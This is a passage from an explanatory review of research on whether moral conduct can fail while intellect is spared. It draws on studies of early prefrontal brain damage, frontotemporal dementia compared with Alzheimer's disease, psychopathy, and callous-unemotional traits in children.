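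A bigger difficulty is the exact location of the damage. Anderson and colleagues divided each frontal lobe into regions and estimated how much of each region was lost. The girl had lost at least three-quarters of the ventromedial region on the right, more than any other patient. Three of the six patients with severe problems had no visible damage to that region on either side. All three had damage to the white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex, which may have cut the region's connections, but this is a guess. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that early prefrontal damage often ruins social development, but much weaker evidence that the vmPFC in particular is responsible. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* does report that, in published cases, early damage to the outer upper part of the frontal lobes has been less disabling than damage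 to the lower, inner and front parts.

The psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew them and knew the purpose of the study. Two of the seven patients appear to be the man and woman described in 1999, so not all the cases are new. The researchers did not select patients for bad conduct, but doctors may have been more likely to refer badly behaved children to the registry.

### Self-serving choices

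In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and others at Iowa compared early and late damage. Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*, gives the group sizes: eight people with vmPFC damage acquired at 16 or earlier, nine with early damage elsewhere, six with vmPFC damage acquired in adulthood and twelve healthy people. Data on the last two groups came from a study published in 2007. Not everyone in the early vmPFC group was injured in infancy. The group also came from the same registry as the seven patients above, so some people may have been in both studies.

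Participants read 50 short scenarios, each ending in a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" In the self-serving scenarios, the participant would gain by breaking a moral rule, for example by lying on a CV or pushing an annoying boss off a building. In others, a minor wrong would help someone else, such as lying to save people from physical harm. Some scenarios posed hard dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to save a group of people, and some had no moral content.

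The early vmPFC group accepted significantly more of the self-serving acts than any other group, according to University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014). People injured before five accepted the most, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Those injured as adults rarely accepted them, much like healthy people. The early group did not differ from the others on scenarios with no moral content or on minor wrongs that help someone else. The comparison with the nine people who had early damage elsewhere in the brain makes it unlikely that just any early brain injury produces this pattern. The trend with age is much less certain because it depends on dividing eight people into two smaller groups.

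Taber-Thomas and his colleagues also reanalysed prisoners' answers to similar scenarios and found that those with psychopathy were more likely than the others to accept self-serving acts. They concluded that early vmPFC dysfunction may be one route to psychopathy. But Daniel Tranel, the study's senior author, notes that brain scans of people with psychopathy typically look normal, and most callous children have no known brain injury. The patients' crimes also differ from those of people with psychopathy. The two patients from 1999 were impulsive and made childish attempts to cover up what they had done, and G.K. signed his own vandalism. B.W., however, planned his attack on his father.

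The early patients usually agreed to lie to protect others, which the Iowa researchers took as a sign that they care about other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. That may be too generous, because agreeing to such a lie on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. The researchers also asked "Would you?", not whether the act was acceptable, and people can answer the two questions differently, as Tassy's students did. The early patients may have known that pushing the boss was wrong but been more willing to say they would do it.

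### Learning values and acting on them

Anderson's group proposed in 1999 that early damage prevents children from acquiring moral knowledge that adults already have when they are injured. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry and gets a scolding, and after many such episodes the thought of grabbing begins to feel bad. If the prefrontal cortex links an act to the feeling that followed it, a child without a working one would not learn this from the scolding. The gambling results fit this explanation. Early and late patients fail the game in the same way, so both seem unable to learn from penalties, but the late patients had decades to learn right from wrong before their injuries. The vmPFC may therefore matter for acquiring values as well as for acting on them.

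Early damage may also affect more of the brain than a scan shows. Boes and colleagues cite animal studies to suggest that distant regions need a working vmPFC to develop normally. If so, a frontal lesion in an infant affects more of the brain than the same lesion in an adult, and the early patients' moral reasoning may suffer because of problems elsewhere in the brain. Their lives also differ from those of patients injured as adults. A teenager who moves from one treatment centre to another has few lasting friendships in which to learn consideration, whatever caused the original problems.

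Larger studies of children support a link between early damage and immature moral reasoning, though the link is not confined to infancy or to the vmPFC. Weil, Crevier and Beauchamp, in *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions*, tested 15 young people aged 8 to 16 with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, some of whom had been as old as 13 when the damage occurred. Their reasoning was less mature than that of 15 healthy children. Lloyd and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and conclude that earlier damage tends to impair moral thinking more. It is less certain that earlier damage also makes everyday life worse. Anderson and Barrash (2006), in *Impairments of emotion and real-world complex behavior following childhood- or adult-onset damage*, report only that the long-term effects of childhood damage were "at least as severe" as those of adult damage.

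Immature reasoning cannot explain all of these patients' conduct. Price and colleagues cite research in which nearly 80% of middle-class American boys had moved beyond Kohlberg's first two stages by adolescence. Presumably few of the remaining boys, about one in five, stole from their families or attacked their parents.

The patients had learned some morality. G.K. could explain why a life matters more than money, and B.W. knew that punching someone is wrong because it hurts. But Anderson's group found that they lacked more complex social knowledge, such as how to recognise what is at stake in a dispute or think of several ways to resolve it. Early damage seems to leave people with some simple rules, but a poor grasp of how to apply them and little inclination to follow them.

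## What does frontotemporal dementia take away first?

Unlike children injured in infancy, people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) learned how to treat others and acted on it for decades before they fell ill. Their conduct usually changes first, but in many patients memory and reasoning are already declining by the first clinic visit.

### From first signs to late disease

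Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Case report*, describe a married father of three in his mid-forties who had worked for the same Swiss company for more than twenty years and was president of a sports club. In 2019 he began sending his children insulting messages, broke down a door and withdrew from the family for long periods, even on holiday. His wife filed for divorce and his employer dismissed him. A month later he e-mailed a former business associate, demanding several thousand francs and threatening to report the associate to the police for illegal activities. Around the same time he made sexual advances by e-mail to a woman in the club.

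A psychiatrist initially suspected a psychotic episode, and the first reading of the man's brain scan was reassuring. Doctors diagnosed bvFTD ten months after the offences, after a second look at the scan showed mild shrinkage of the right frontal lobe. Two years after the offences, he could not hold a proper conversation and needed help with most everyday tasks. Forensic experts judged him unlikely to reoffend, partly because he could no longer use a computer.

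His decline was fast, but it followed the typical order. People with bvFTD generally lose the ability to start activities first, then to plan them, and then to manage basic self-care, according to *Decline in activities of daily living in the rarer dementias*. Most have severe trouble with daily life within five years of the first symptoms, though *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* stresses that the pace varies widely. *Frontotemporal dementia* reports survival of 6 to 11 years from the first symptoms.

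*Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* summarises the diagnostic criteria, which require at least three of six features. Five are disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive behaviour and changes in diet. The sixth is poor executive function on testing, with memory and spatial ability relatively spared. Someone whose memory declines as early as their conduct is therefore less likely to be diagnosed, so the definition creates some of the contrast between conduct and intellect.

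### How much of the intellect is spared?

Reul, Lohmann and colleagues (2017), in *Can cognitive assessment really discriminate early stages of Alzheimer's*, looked back at the tests that 26 people with bvFTD and 43 with Alzheimer's disease had taken when they first came to a German memory clinic. They left out anyone with advanced disease, and they checked the diagnoses against brain scans, spinal fluid and a later visit. The people with bvFTD had had symptoms for 29 months on average. Converted to the IQ scale, the group averages were:

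| Test | bvFTD | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a drawing | 102 | 84 |
| Naming objects | 98 | 84 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 81 | 74 |
| Joining numbers and letters in alternation | 78 | 52 |
| Recalling a word list | 74 | 55 |
| Recognising emotions in faces | 65 | 71 |

The average patient with bvFTD could copy a drawing and name objects as well as a healthy person. But 31% to 50% of the bvFTD group failed each memory test, and more than half failed at repeating digits backwards. Reul and colleagues counted a score below about 78 as a failure, and only about 7% of healthy people score that low. Still, people with Alzheimer's disease did significantly worse than the bvFTD group at recalling words, copying the drawing and switching between numbers and letters. The bvFTD group did significantly worse only at imitating facial postures.

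Patients studied earlier in the disease seem less impaired. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a large study in which people at the mildest stage of bvFTD had relatively well-preserved attention, memory and cognitive control. However, they were slow and insensitive to their own mistakes, and they made more errors than people with Alzheimer's disease who were two stages further on. The review suggests that some of their low scores came from not caring about accuracy, which would mean that the tests overstated their loss of intellect.

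However, *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* argues that the vast majority of patients have major cognitive deficits early on, and that the short screening tests doctors commonly use may miss them. Roca and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since lower general intelligence accounted for their patients' poor card sorting and fluency. Most people with bvFTD seem to keep some abilities at first, but far fewer keep nearly all of them.

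Other cognitive abilities soon decline too. Zhang, Irish and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and cognitive profiles in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease*, followed 84 people with bvFTD and 49 with Alzheimer's disease for an average of just over two years. Attention, memory, fluency, language and spatial ability all declined, at rates that did not differ detectably between the two diseases. The people with Alzheimer's disease had worse attention and memory overall. Those with bvFTD had less motivation, stranger eating habits and more abnormal behaviour, and managed daily life less well despite their better memories.

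### How often does conduct break down?

The best-confirmed figures come from Sweden. In *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) reviewed the medical records of 220 people whose diagnosis pathologists had verified after death. They counted behaviour as criminal if it broke the law or could have had legal consequences, whether or not anyone reported it. Of the 119 people with frontotemporal dementia, 50 (42.0%) had behaved criminally at some point in their illness, compared with 15 of the 101 with Alzheimer's disease (14.9%). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds were 3.5 times as high in the frontotemporal group. Among those who offended, 82% of the frontotemporal group and 53% of the Alzheimer's group did so more than once.

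Traffic offences were the most common named category in the frontotemporal group (18.5%), followed by theft (13.4%) and sexual advances (9.2%), some of them towards young children. The figure for each category was 2.0% in the Alzheimer's group. Police contact because of criminal behaviour was much rarer than the behaviour itself, at 15.1% in the frontotemporal group and 2.0% in the Alzheimer's group.

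These figures include people with diseases related to bvFTD that mainly affect language or movement, who probably pulled the rate down. Of the 44 people whose brains contained deposits of the protein tau, many of whom had movement disorders, 14% had behaved criminally, compared with 59% of the other 75. Liljegren and colleagues suggest that the location of the damage may matter more than the protein, because many of the tau cases had damage mainly in the brainstem and other midline structures, while those in the other group had it in the cortex. The rates exclude physical aggression towards people, which the same researchers had covered separately. The researchers knew each person's diagnosis when they read the records, so they may have looked harder for misconduct in the frontotemporal cases.

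For bvFTD itself, Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, report a higher rate. They combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people with various dementias and related diseases. The average rate of criminal behaviour was about 53% in bvFTD and 12% in Alzheimer's disease. In studies that measured both groups the same way, the odds were about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's disease. The total is a little misleading, since 94% of the people had Alzheimer's disease and only 339 had a specific diagnosis of bvFTD. The behaviour counted as "criminal" ranged from homicide to urinating in public, and most offences were minor.

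Figures from police registers are much lower. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* (Veggi and Roveta, 2025) describes a nationwide Finnish study in which 7.2% of men and 2.0% of women with frontotemporal dementia offended after their diagnosis, compared with 2.8% and 0.4% of those with Alzheimer's disease. The gap between 53% and 7% arises partly because families and doctors see much that the police never record.

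Schroeter and colleagues note that Finns with frontotemporal dementia offended more than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, women with the disease offended at a similar rate to other women, and men with it offended less than other men. Greater supervision may explain some of the fall, but offending also takes ability. A person who can no longer drive, write an e-mail or leave the house alone has few ways to break the law, even if they care little about it.

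### The contrast with Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease offend far less than people with bvFTD, even though they remember less and, in Reul's sample, were also worse at switching between rules. So dementia does not lead to offending simply by weakening the intellect. A healthy comparison group could not have shown this, because healthy people differ from patients in both intellect and conduct. Both patient groups have a progressive brain disease, anxious relatives and a shrinking role in the world, so these can't explain the difference in offending either.

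Even when the two groups do similar things, the causes often differ. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease* attributes offences in Alzheimer's disease mostly to people being overtaxed, for example by forgetting to pay bills or causing an accident in confusing traffic. In the Swedish records, people with Alzheimer's disease also got into financial trouble by forgetting their monthly bills, whereas people with frontotemporal dementia bought run-down property and sold it at a heavy loss, or blackmailed younger relatives to cover their debts. The only category of misbehaviour more common in Alzheimer's disease was urinating or defecating in the wrong place, which Liljegren and colleagues attributed to incontinence and severe confusion.

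One weakness of this argument is that memory is only part of the intellect. Good conduct may depend on executive function, which most people with Alzheimer's disease keep for longer. A rare form of the disease that impairs planning and control first allows a partial check. *Uncovering the distinct macro-scale anatomy of dysexecutive and behavioural degenerative diseases* reports that people with this form did worse than people with bvFTD on nearly all cognitive tests, but were less likely to be socially disinhibited or to lack empathy. Another rare form of Alzheimer's disease begins with changes in behaviour, and *Cognitive and neuroimaging trajectories in the behavioral variant of Alzheimer's disease* describes it as clinically similar to bvFTD. The contrast with bvFTD therefore holds for typical Alzheimer's disease, but not for everyone with the diagnosis.

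People with typical Alzheimer's disease mostly still treat others decently even when their intellect has declined badly. This comes close to completing a double dissociation between intelligence and moral conduct. But Alzheimer's differs from bvFTD only in degree, because more than half of the Swedish Alzheimer's patients behaved inappropriately in some way, and people with bvFTD also lose intellectual ability.

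### Trading shocks for money

Crime figures don't measure how people weighed the harm they did. Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, tried to measure this in 23 people with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. The groups scored similarly on a short cognitive screening test (20.8 and 19.1 out of 30).

On each of 82 trials, the participant chose between more electric shocks for more money and fewer shocks for less money. Sometimes the shocks were for the participant and sometimes for a stranger, but the participant always got the money. For ethical reasons nobody received any shocks, and the researchers did not pretend otherwise. They then estimated how much each person disliked causing harm, using the formula

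difference in value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Here κ (kappa) is a weight that runs from 0, for a person who considers only the money, to 1, for a person who considers only the shocks. The two options are equally attractive when the extra money per extra shock equals κ / (1 − κ). Someone with a κ of 0.7 would want about 2.3 units of money for each extra shock, while someone with a κ of 0.37 would accept about 0.6.

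Phan and colleagues found a difference of the same size as in that example. After adjustment for age, sex and the screening score, κ for shocks to a stranger was 0.33 lower in bvFTD than in Alzheimer's disease (p = 0.01). People with a lower κ for the stranger broke more rules in daily life, according to relatives and others who knew them well, and were more callous and self-centred and less concerned about other people. They also had a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal region. κ for the stranger had no detectable relation to aggressive behaviour or to scores on a brief test of attention and executive function.

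Many of these links come from pooling two groups that differed in almost every respect, so they may partly reflect differences between the diseases. The link with callousness is better supported because it also held among the people with bvFTD alone. The study had no healthy control group, so it cannot show how far people with either disease differ from healthy people. Because the shocks were imaginary, a low κ might mean only that a person did not bother to imagine them.

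People with bvFTD were also less averse to shocks for themselves, by almost the same amount (0.32, p = 0.03), which is the hardest result for a purely moral interpretation to explain. Lockwood's patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, were as willing as anyone to work for their own benefit. The loss in bvFTD seems to go beyond concern for others. Phan and colleagues cite earlier findings that people with the disease react less to losing money and to unpleasant smells, so bad outcomes in general may trouble them less.

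### Lost control or lost knowledge?

People might also behave badly because they no longer understand social life, or because they understand it but cannot use what they know. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested a theory that combines both explanations. It holds that the front of the temporal lobes stores social knowledge, such as what an insult is, and the prefrontal cortex selects and controls what a person does with it. On this theory, bvFTD mainly damages that control, while semantic dementia, a related disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words, objects and people are, mainly damages the stored knowledge.

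Rouse and colleagues tested executive function, general knowledge and social knowledge in 26 people with bvFTD and 21 with semantic dementia. The tests of social knowledge covered recognising emotions, understanding social norms and detecting sarcasm. Carers filled in questionnaires about the participants' behaviour, and a statistical analysis grouped their answers into three dimensions: apathy, "challenging behaviours" and trouble with everyday living.

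Apathy was worse in people with poorer executive function but had no detectable link with loss of knowledge. Challenging behaviours were not associated with either. These results are only partial evidence about moral conduct, because the "challenging" dimension combined impulsive and abnormal behaviour with low mood, odd beliefs and overeating, and the study did not measure loss of empathy separately. Combining these symptoms could easily have hidden a link between lost knowledge and a specific behaviour such as tactlessness. The "apathy" dimension also included emotional insensitivity, so some of the coldness that relatives experience may be associated with executive decline.

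Comparing the two diseases gives better evidence against lost knowledge as the main cause in bvFTD. The people with semantic dementia had lost more social knowledge but behaved better on average. Of 45 behaviours and everyday difficulties on one questionnaire, 25 were significantly more common in bvFTD and none was significantly more common in semantic dementia. Lost knowledge could still contribute to bad behaviour. In the analysis by Schroeter and colleagues, about a third of people with semantic dementia had behaved criminally, though the spread of the disease into the frontal lobes could explain this just as well.

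### Indifference or disinhibition?

A year after the offences, the Swiss man who blackmailed his associate told the forensic experts that he had known his actions were illegal but had put short-term profit ahead of the legal consequences. He had also written a letter of apology to the first victim and accepted that the complaint was justified. He had memory problems and delusions by the time he spoke to the experts, so his account is uncertain evidence of what he thought during the offences. Even if he did know that his actions were illegal, he may not have understood why they were wrong.

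Other patients resemble him. Liljegren and colleagues found that several people with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that their criminal behaviour was inappropriate, but they carried on and made excuses for it. The review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* covers a study of 26 patients, which also found that they still knew moral norms.

Such people may know the rules and have stopped caring, or they may still care but be unable to stop themselves. Sfera, Osorio and colleagues (2014) lean towards the second view in *Neurodegeneration Behind Bars*, arguing that people with bvFTD often appreciate right and wrong but may be physically incapable of acting accordingly. Disinhibition naturally explains a crude remark or a sudden grope. It explains blackmail less well, since the man had to choose a victim, think of a threat and name a price, although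 a person can also send a reckless e-mail on impulse. The experts combined the two ideas, concluding that he could not inhibit his behaviour, mainly because emotional blunting had made him indifferent to the risks. They found him not criminally responsible.

The harm-aversion study does not settle the question. People with bvFTD chose roughly as a disinhibited person might, taking the larger sum without weighing the shocks, whoever would receive them. But if poor self-control were the whole explanation, the people who cared least about the shocks should also have had the most outbursts and the weakest executive scores. They did not, but they were more callous and more likely to break rules. Phan and colleagues suggest that rule-breaking comes from indifference to harm, while aggression comes from strong emotional reactions. This is still a hypothesis, because the study had only 43 patients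 and the shocks were imaginary, but it would explain why the same disease can make one person steal calmly and another shout at strangers.

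## How intelligent are adults with psychopathy, and what do they lack?

Adults with psychopathy usually have no known brain injury, and no disease that will later erode their intellect. In the early nineteenth century, the French physician Philippe Pinel held that they combined antisocial tendencies with an intact intellect. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley went further in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), listing "good intelligence" among 16 characteristics of the psychopath. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) quotes his description of the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person". Novelists and film-makers have continued to portray psychopaths as clever, with characters such as Hannibal Lecter.

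### Intelligence test scores

People with psychopathy are, on average, about as intelligent as other people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled 94 studies with 46,784 participants and found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and IQ. Someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would therefore be expected to score about one IQ point below average.

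The analysis also covered antisocial personality disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis based mainly on behaviour, and conduct disorder, a related diagnosis in children and adolescents. Most people with antisocial personality disorder score too low on the checklist to count as having psychopathy. The table also splits each factor of the checklist into two narrower groups of traits.

| Measure | Correlation with IQ | Statistically significant? |
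|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, total score | −0.07 | Yes |
| Factor 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Interpersonal traits (charm, lying, manipulation) | 0.14 | Yes |
| Emotional traits (shallow feeling, lack of remorse and empathy) | −0.16 | Yes |
| Factor 2 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Lifestyle traits (impulsivity, irresponsibility) | −0.05 | No |
| Antisocial traits (early misbehaviour, crime) | −0.12 | No |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 | Yes |
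| Conduct disorder | −0.11 | Yes |

The negative correlation for Factor 2 is unsurprising, because impulsive people and offenders tend to score lower on intelligence tests whether or not they have psychopathy. Factor 1 as a whole has almost no association with IQ because it combines charm and manipulativeness, which are associated with slightly higher IQ, with coldness and lack of remorse, which are associated with slightly lower IQ. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that Cleckley's impression came from charming people with psychopathy. Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, found a similar pattern among 254 young men who had been in custody in New Mexico. Their IQ had no association with Factor 1 (0.03), a negative one with Factor 2 (−0.19) and a positive one with interpersonal traits (0.13).

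The figures for the four narrower groups of traits are the least certain, because each is based on no more than about a dozen results. The studies' results also differed by more than chance would explain.

Prison samples can distort these correlations. Nearly everyone in prison has behaved antisocially, so psychopathy scores vary less than they do outside, which makes an association harder to detect. This may be why the correlation was close to zero in all-male samples (−0.03), many of them prisoners, but clearer in all-female ones (−0.19). Also, if low intelligence and psychopathy each make prison more likely, prisoners without psychopathy will more often have low intelligence, and those with psychopathy will seem more intelligent by comparison. But callous people who are intelligent enough to avoid conviction will be missing from these samples. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found no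 reliable difference in the overall correlation between prison, clinical and community samples, which makes it less likely that prison is masking a large effect.

The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development avoids the problem because it has followed 411 boys from a white working-class area of London since they were eight. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, analysed 292 of them, using a vocabulary test and a pattern-completion test from age eight and a shortened psychopathy checklist from age 48. Boys with lower test scores had slightly more psychopathic traits forty years later, with standardised associations between −0.17 and −0.26 for the total score and Factor 2. They were also slightly colder, but no more or less charming and manipulative. Family background, measured by the father's occupation,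 did not explain the results.

Because these tests came so early, the lower scores cannot be the result of antisocial teenagers missing school. But the men's psychopathy scores were generally low, so the study is more informative about mild traits than about the full condition.

Cleckley's claim of superior intelligence therefore looks wrong, but Pinel's more modest one mostly holds up, as it did among Radecki's prisoners.

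It is unclear whether intelligence restrains people with psychopathy or makes them more dangerous. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite one study in which brighter people with psychopathic traits committed more violence and another that found no relationship. Bate and colleagues describe research in which offenders with higher verbal intelligence tended to start committing crimes earlier if they had psychopathy, but later if they did not. They also cite a study in which offenders with high psychopathy and relatively low intelligence were the most likely to commit further sexual offences.

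### Understanding feelings and being moved by them

The usual view is that people with psychopathy lack empathy. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, and cognitive empathy is working out what that person feels. Radecki and colleagues distinguish both from empathic concern, which is caring about the other person's welfare. On the standard account, people with psychopathy have little affective empathy or empathic concern but normal cognitive empathy. For example, a swindler with psychopathy could recognize a victim's distress but feel nothing about it.

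Among Radecki's prisoners, the 178 men with high psychopathy scores reported feeling less concern for others and taking other people's point of view less often than the 289 with low scores. The difference in perspective-taking disappeared when the researchers adjusted for concern, but the difference in concern remained when they adjusted for perspective-taking. One interpretation is that the men with high scores seldom considered other people's point of view because they cared little about other people. Radecki and colleagues add that two earlier meta-analyses, including Campos and Pasion's *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), also linked psychopathy mainly to reduced affective empathy and concern.

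Radecki's results depend on what prisoners wrote about themselves, whereas a task with right answers can test ability. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, showed 227 adults in the UK 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. Participants chose which of four words best described the person's state of mind, then rated how much they empathised with them from 0 to 9. Those with more psychopathic traits chose the right word about as often as anyone else (a correlation of −0.04), but rated their own empathy lower (−0.35). They were also no worse at naming the emotions in short videos of faces.

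When the same people answered a questionnaire, however, those with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at understanding others (−0.54) and less moved by them (−0.40). People's opinions of their own understanding had no detectable relation to how well they did with the photographs (−0.06). Some of the link between psychopathic traits and poor self-rated understanding may be artificial, because the two questionnaires ask similar things. The link could also reflect motivation. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, cite a meta-analysis suggesting that empathy questionnaires measure how much people want to empathise more than how well they can. If so, people with psychopathic traits were reporting that they seldom try to empathise.

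The photograph task has a weakness too, because only half of it is a test. Participants had to identify the emotions correctly to score well on understanding, but they rated for themselves how moved they were. Someone who likes to seem tough might give low ratings whatever they felt. Shukla and Upadhyay's own meta-analysis of 14 studies of healthy people found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy, but it again relied on questionnaires.

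Psychopathy is also associated with a slightly weaker ability to read other people. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants, who did tasks such as judging a person's state of mind from the eyes or spotting a social blunder in a story. People with more psychopathic traits did worse (−0.13), especially if they had more of the interpersonal and emotional traits. The equivalent figure for schizophrenia is around 0.5. A deficit as small as the one in psychopathy seems unlikely to explain why someone exploits other people. Utanğaç and Lander could easily have missed it, because a study needs about 388 participants to have a good chance of detecting an association this small.

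### Emotional reactions

Bodily reactions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. Bate and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with psychopathy had weaker sweating and startle responses than others to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, though their facial expressions and what they said about the pictures were normal. But in their own study of 50 students, sweating had no overall association with psychopathic traits.

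A meta-analysis of eight studies, mostly of male offenders, found no sign of an emotional deficit (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*). The correlation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). For Factor 1 alone, it was 0.02.

This result does not show that people with psychopathy have normal feelings. The tasks included naming emotions in faces, gambling, and holding back from pressing a button, and several measure skill or self-control more than feeling. Eisenbarth and colleagues wanted to compare the checklist with self-report questionnaires, so they included only studies that had used both, which left eight of 80 otherwise suitable articles. They also left out brain scans and bodily measurements, which might have detected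 a difference that the behavioural tasks did not.

Questionnaires and trained raters may identify different people as cold. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite research in which self-reports of Factor 1 traits shared less than 3% of their variance with raters' scores. A student who scores high on a questionnaire may therefore have little in common with a prisoner who scores high on the PCL-R, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

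The results might also be inconsistent because people with psychopathy can respond to other people's feelings but usually don't. Utanğaç and Lander cite a brain-scanning study of offenders with psychopathy. When the offenders simply watched other people's emotions, they had less activity than a comparison group in regions associated with empathy. When the researchers told them to empathise, their activity was similar to the comparison group's. Telling participants to pay attention to a face may therefore remove the difference the experiment was meant to find.

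### Brain structure

Any differences in the brains of people with psychopathy are much subtler than damage like EVR's. Radecki and colleagues expected to find less brain tissue, because an earlier meta-analysis covering 519 people had linked psychopathy in men to a smaller volume of grey matter. The volume of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, depends on its thickness and surface area, so they measured the two separately.

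The men with high psychopathy scores had a larger cortical surface than those with low scores, by about 0.39 standard deviations. Of 360 regions, 65 were significantly larger, including parts of the orbital frontal cortex and the insula, a region involved in feeling pain and other bodily states. Cortical thickness did not differ between the groups, but the way it varies from person to person differed less between the front and back of the cortex in the high-scoring group.

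These differences allow some prediction. A statistical model based on surface area accounted for about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 among men whose data the researchers had not used to build it. Thickness accounted for about 6%, and neither measure predicted Factor 2. Neither surface area nor thickness was related to the men's reported empathy, so the study cannot show that a larger cortical surface is linked to caring less about others. The larger surface is also hard to reconcile with the smaller volumes found in earlier research. The conflict may arise because those studies were much smaller and some included people outside prison, but nobody has yet shown this.

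### The sceptics' case

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths doubt much of this research. Courts and parole boards often take a high PCL-R score to mean that an offender is dangerous, untreatable and without a conscience. Their 2020 review found the evidence for these beliefs weak. Utanğaç and Lander report that Larsen and his co-authors found no consistent or replicable evidence of empathy deficits across samples of people with psychopathy. They also doubt claims of abnormal moral judgement. If people with psychopathy lacked something as basic as a conscience, decades of experiments should have detected it reliably.

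The critics also argue that reviews have made the brain findings look more consistent than they are. In 2021 Jalava, Griffiths, Larsen and a colleague compared original studies of brain structure with the reviews that summarised them, and found that null results made up a much smaller share of the findings in the reviews. A review of Radecki's data, for example, could accurately report that 65 regions were larger in psychopathy without mentioning the other 295 or that thickness did not differ.

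Their most serious doubt is whether the PCL-R identifies people without a conscience. A rater who gives a prisoner two points for lack of remorse is offering an informed opinion, not measuring what the prisoner feels. Raters may not believe prisoners who express regret, because lying is another item on the checklist.

The scoring adds to this doubt. Four of the eight Factor 1 items are about charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, and are worth up to eight points. Adding the 24 points available outside Factor 1 gives 32, which is above the usual threshold of 30. A person could therefore, in principle, count as highly psychopathic without scoring any points for lack of remorse, shallow feeling or lack of empathy. Few people are likely to score exactly this way, but men in Radecki's high-scoring group had as few as 8 of the 16 Factor 1 points.

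### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that many of the null results come from studies too small to detect a small deficit reliably. The typical study in Song's meta-analysis had only about a 22% chance of detecting the deficit that emerged when the researchers combined them all. Null results from such studies are weak evidence that people with psychopathy are normal. But a small deficit that appears only after pooling thousands of people is far from the total absence of empathy described in popular accounts.

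Eisenbarth and colleagues accept that the link between psychopathy and reduced emotion may be less robust than most theories assume. But they warn against treating their eight studies as conclusive, and they still describe the wider evidence of emotional impairment as "dramatic and substantial".

The best answer to selective reporting is a large study that also reports what it did not find. Radecki's study does this, and its results partly support both sides. It found structural differences in a sample far larger than most, which counts against the view that no such differences exist. But it did not confirm the reduction in brain tissue that the researchers expected from earlier work, so the sceptics were right to distrust the apparent consensus.

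Defenders can also point out that psychopathy scores predict what people do later. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review of earlier reviews, describes psychopathic traits as relatively stable through life and predictive of outcomes that matter to the courts. Allen and colleagues followed their 254 young men for five years after release. About 65% were arrested for a serious offence and 43% for a violent one. Men with higher psychopathy scores tended to be arrested sooner.

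This is good evidence that the checklist measures something lasting, but weaker evidence that it measures a missing conscience. Factor 2 includes past misbehaviour, which would predict future misbehaviour even in someone who felt guilty about it. Factor 1 also predicted violent arrests when Allen and colleagues analysed it alone, which supports the defenders' case a little more. But the young men who scored high on Factor 1 also tended to score high on Factor 2 (a correlation of 0.54), so their impulsiveness and past offences may account for much of that result.

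## What do callous-unemotional traits in children show?

The checklist for adult psychopathy adds coldness and past misbehaviour into one score, which makes it hard to tell which of them is related to anything else. Researchers who study children usually rate the two separately, so they can ask whether low intelligence goes with misbehaviour or with coldness, and whether a cold child can begin to care.

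### Rating callousness

The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits is a questionnaire with 24 statements, such as "Feels bad or guilty when he/she has done something wrong". Kaouar, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sync*, asked parents to rate each statement from 0 (not at all true) to 3 (definitely true), giving a total between 0 and 72. Favourable statements count in reverse, so a higher total means the parent rated the child as more callous. Teachers and adolescents have their own versions.

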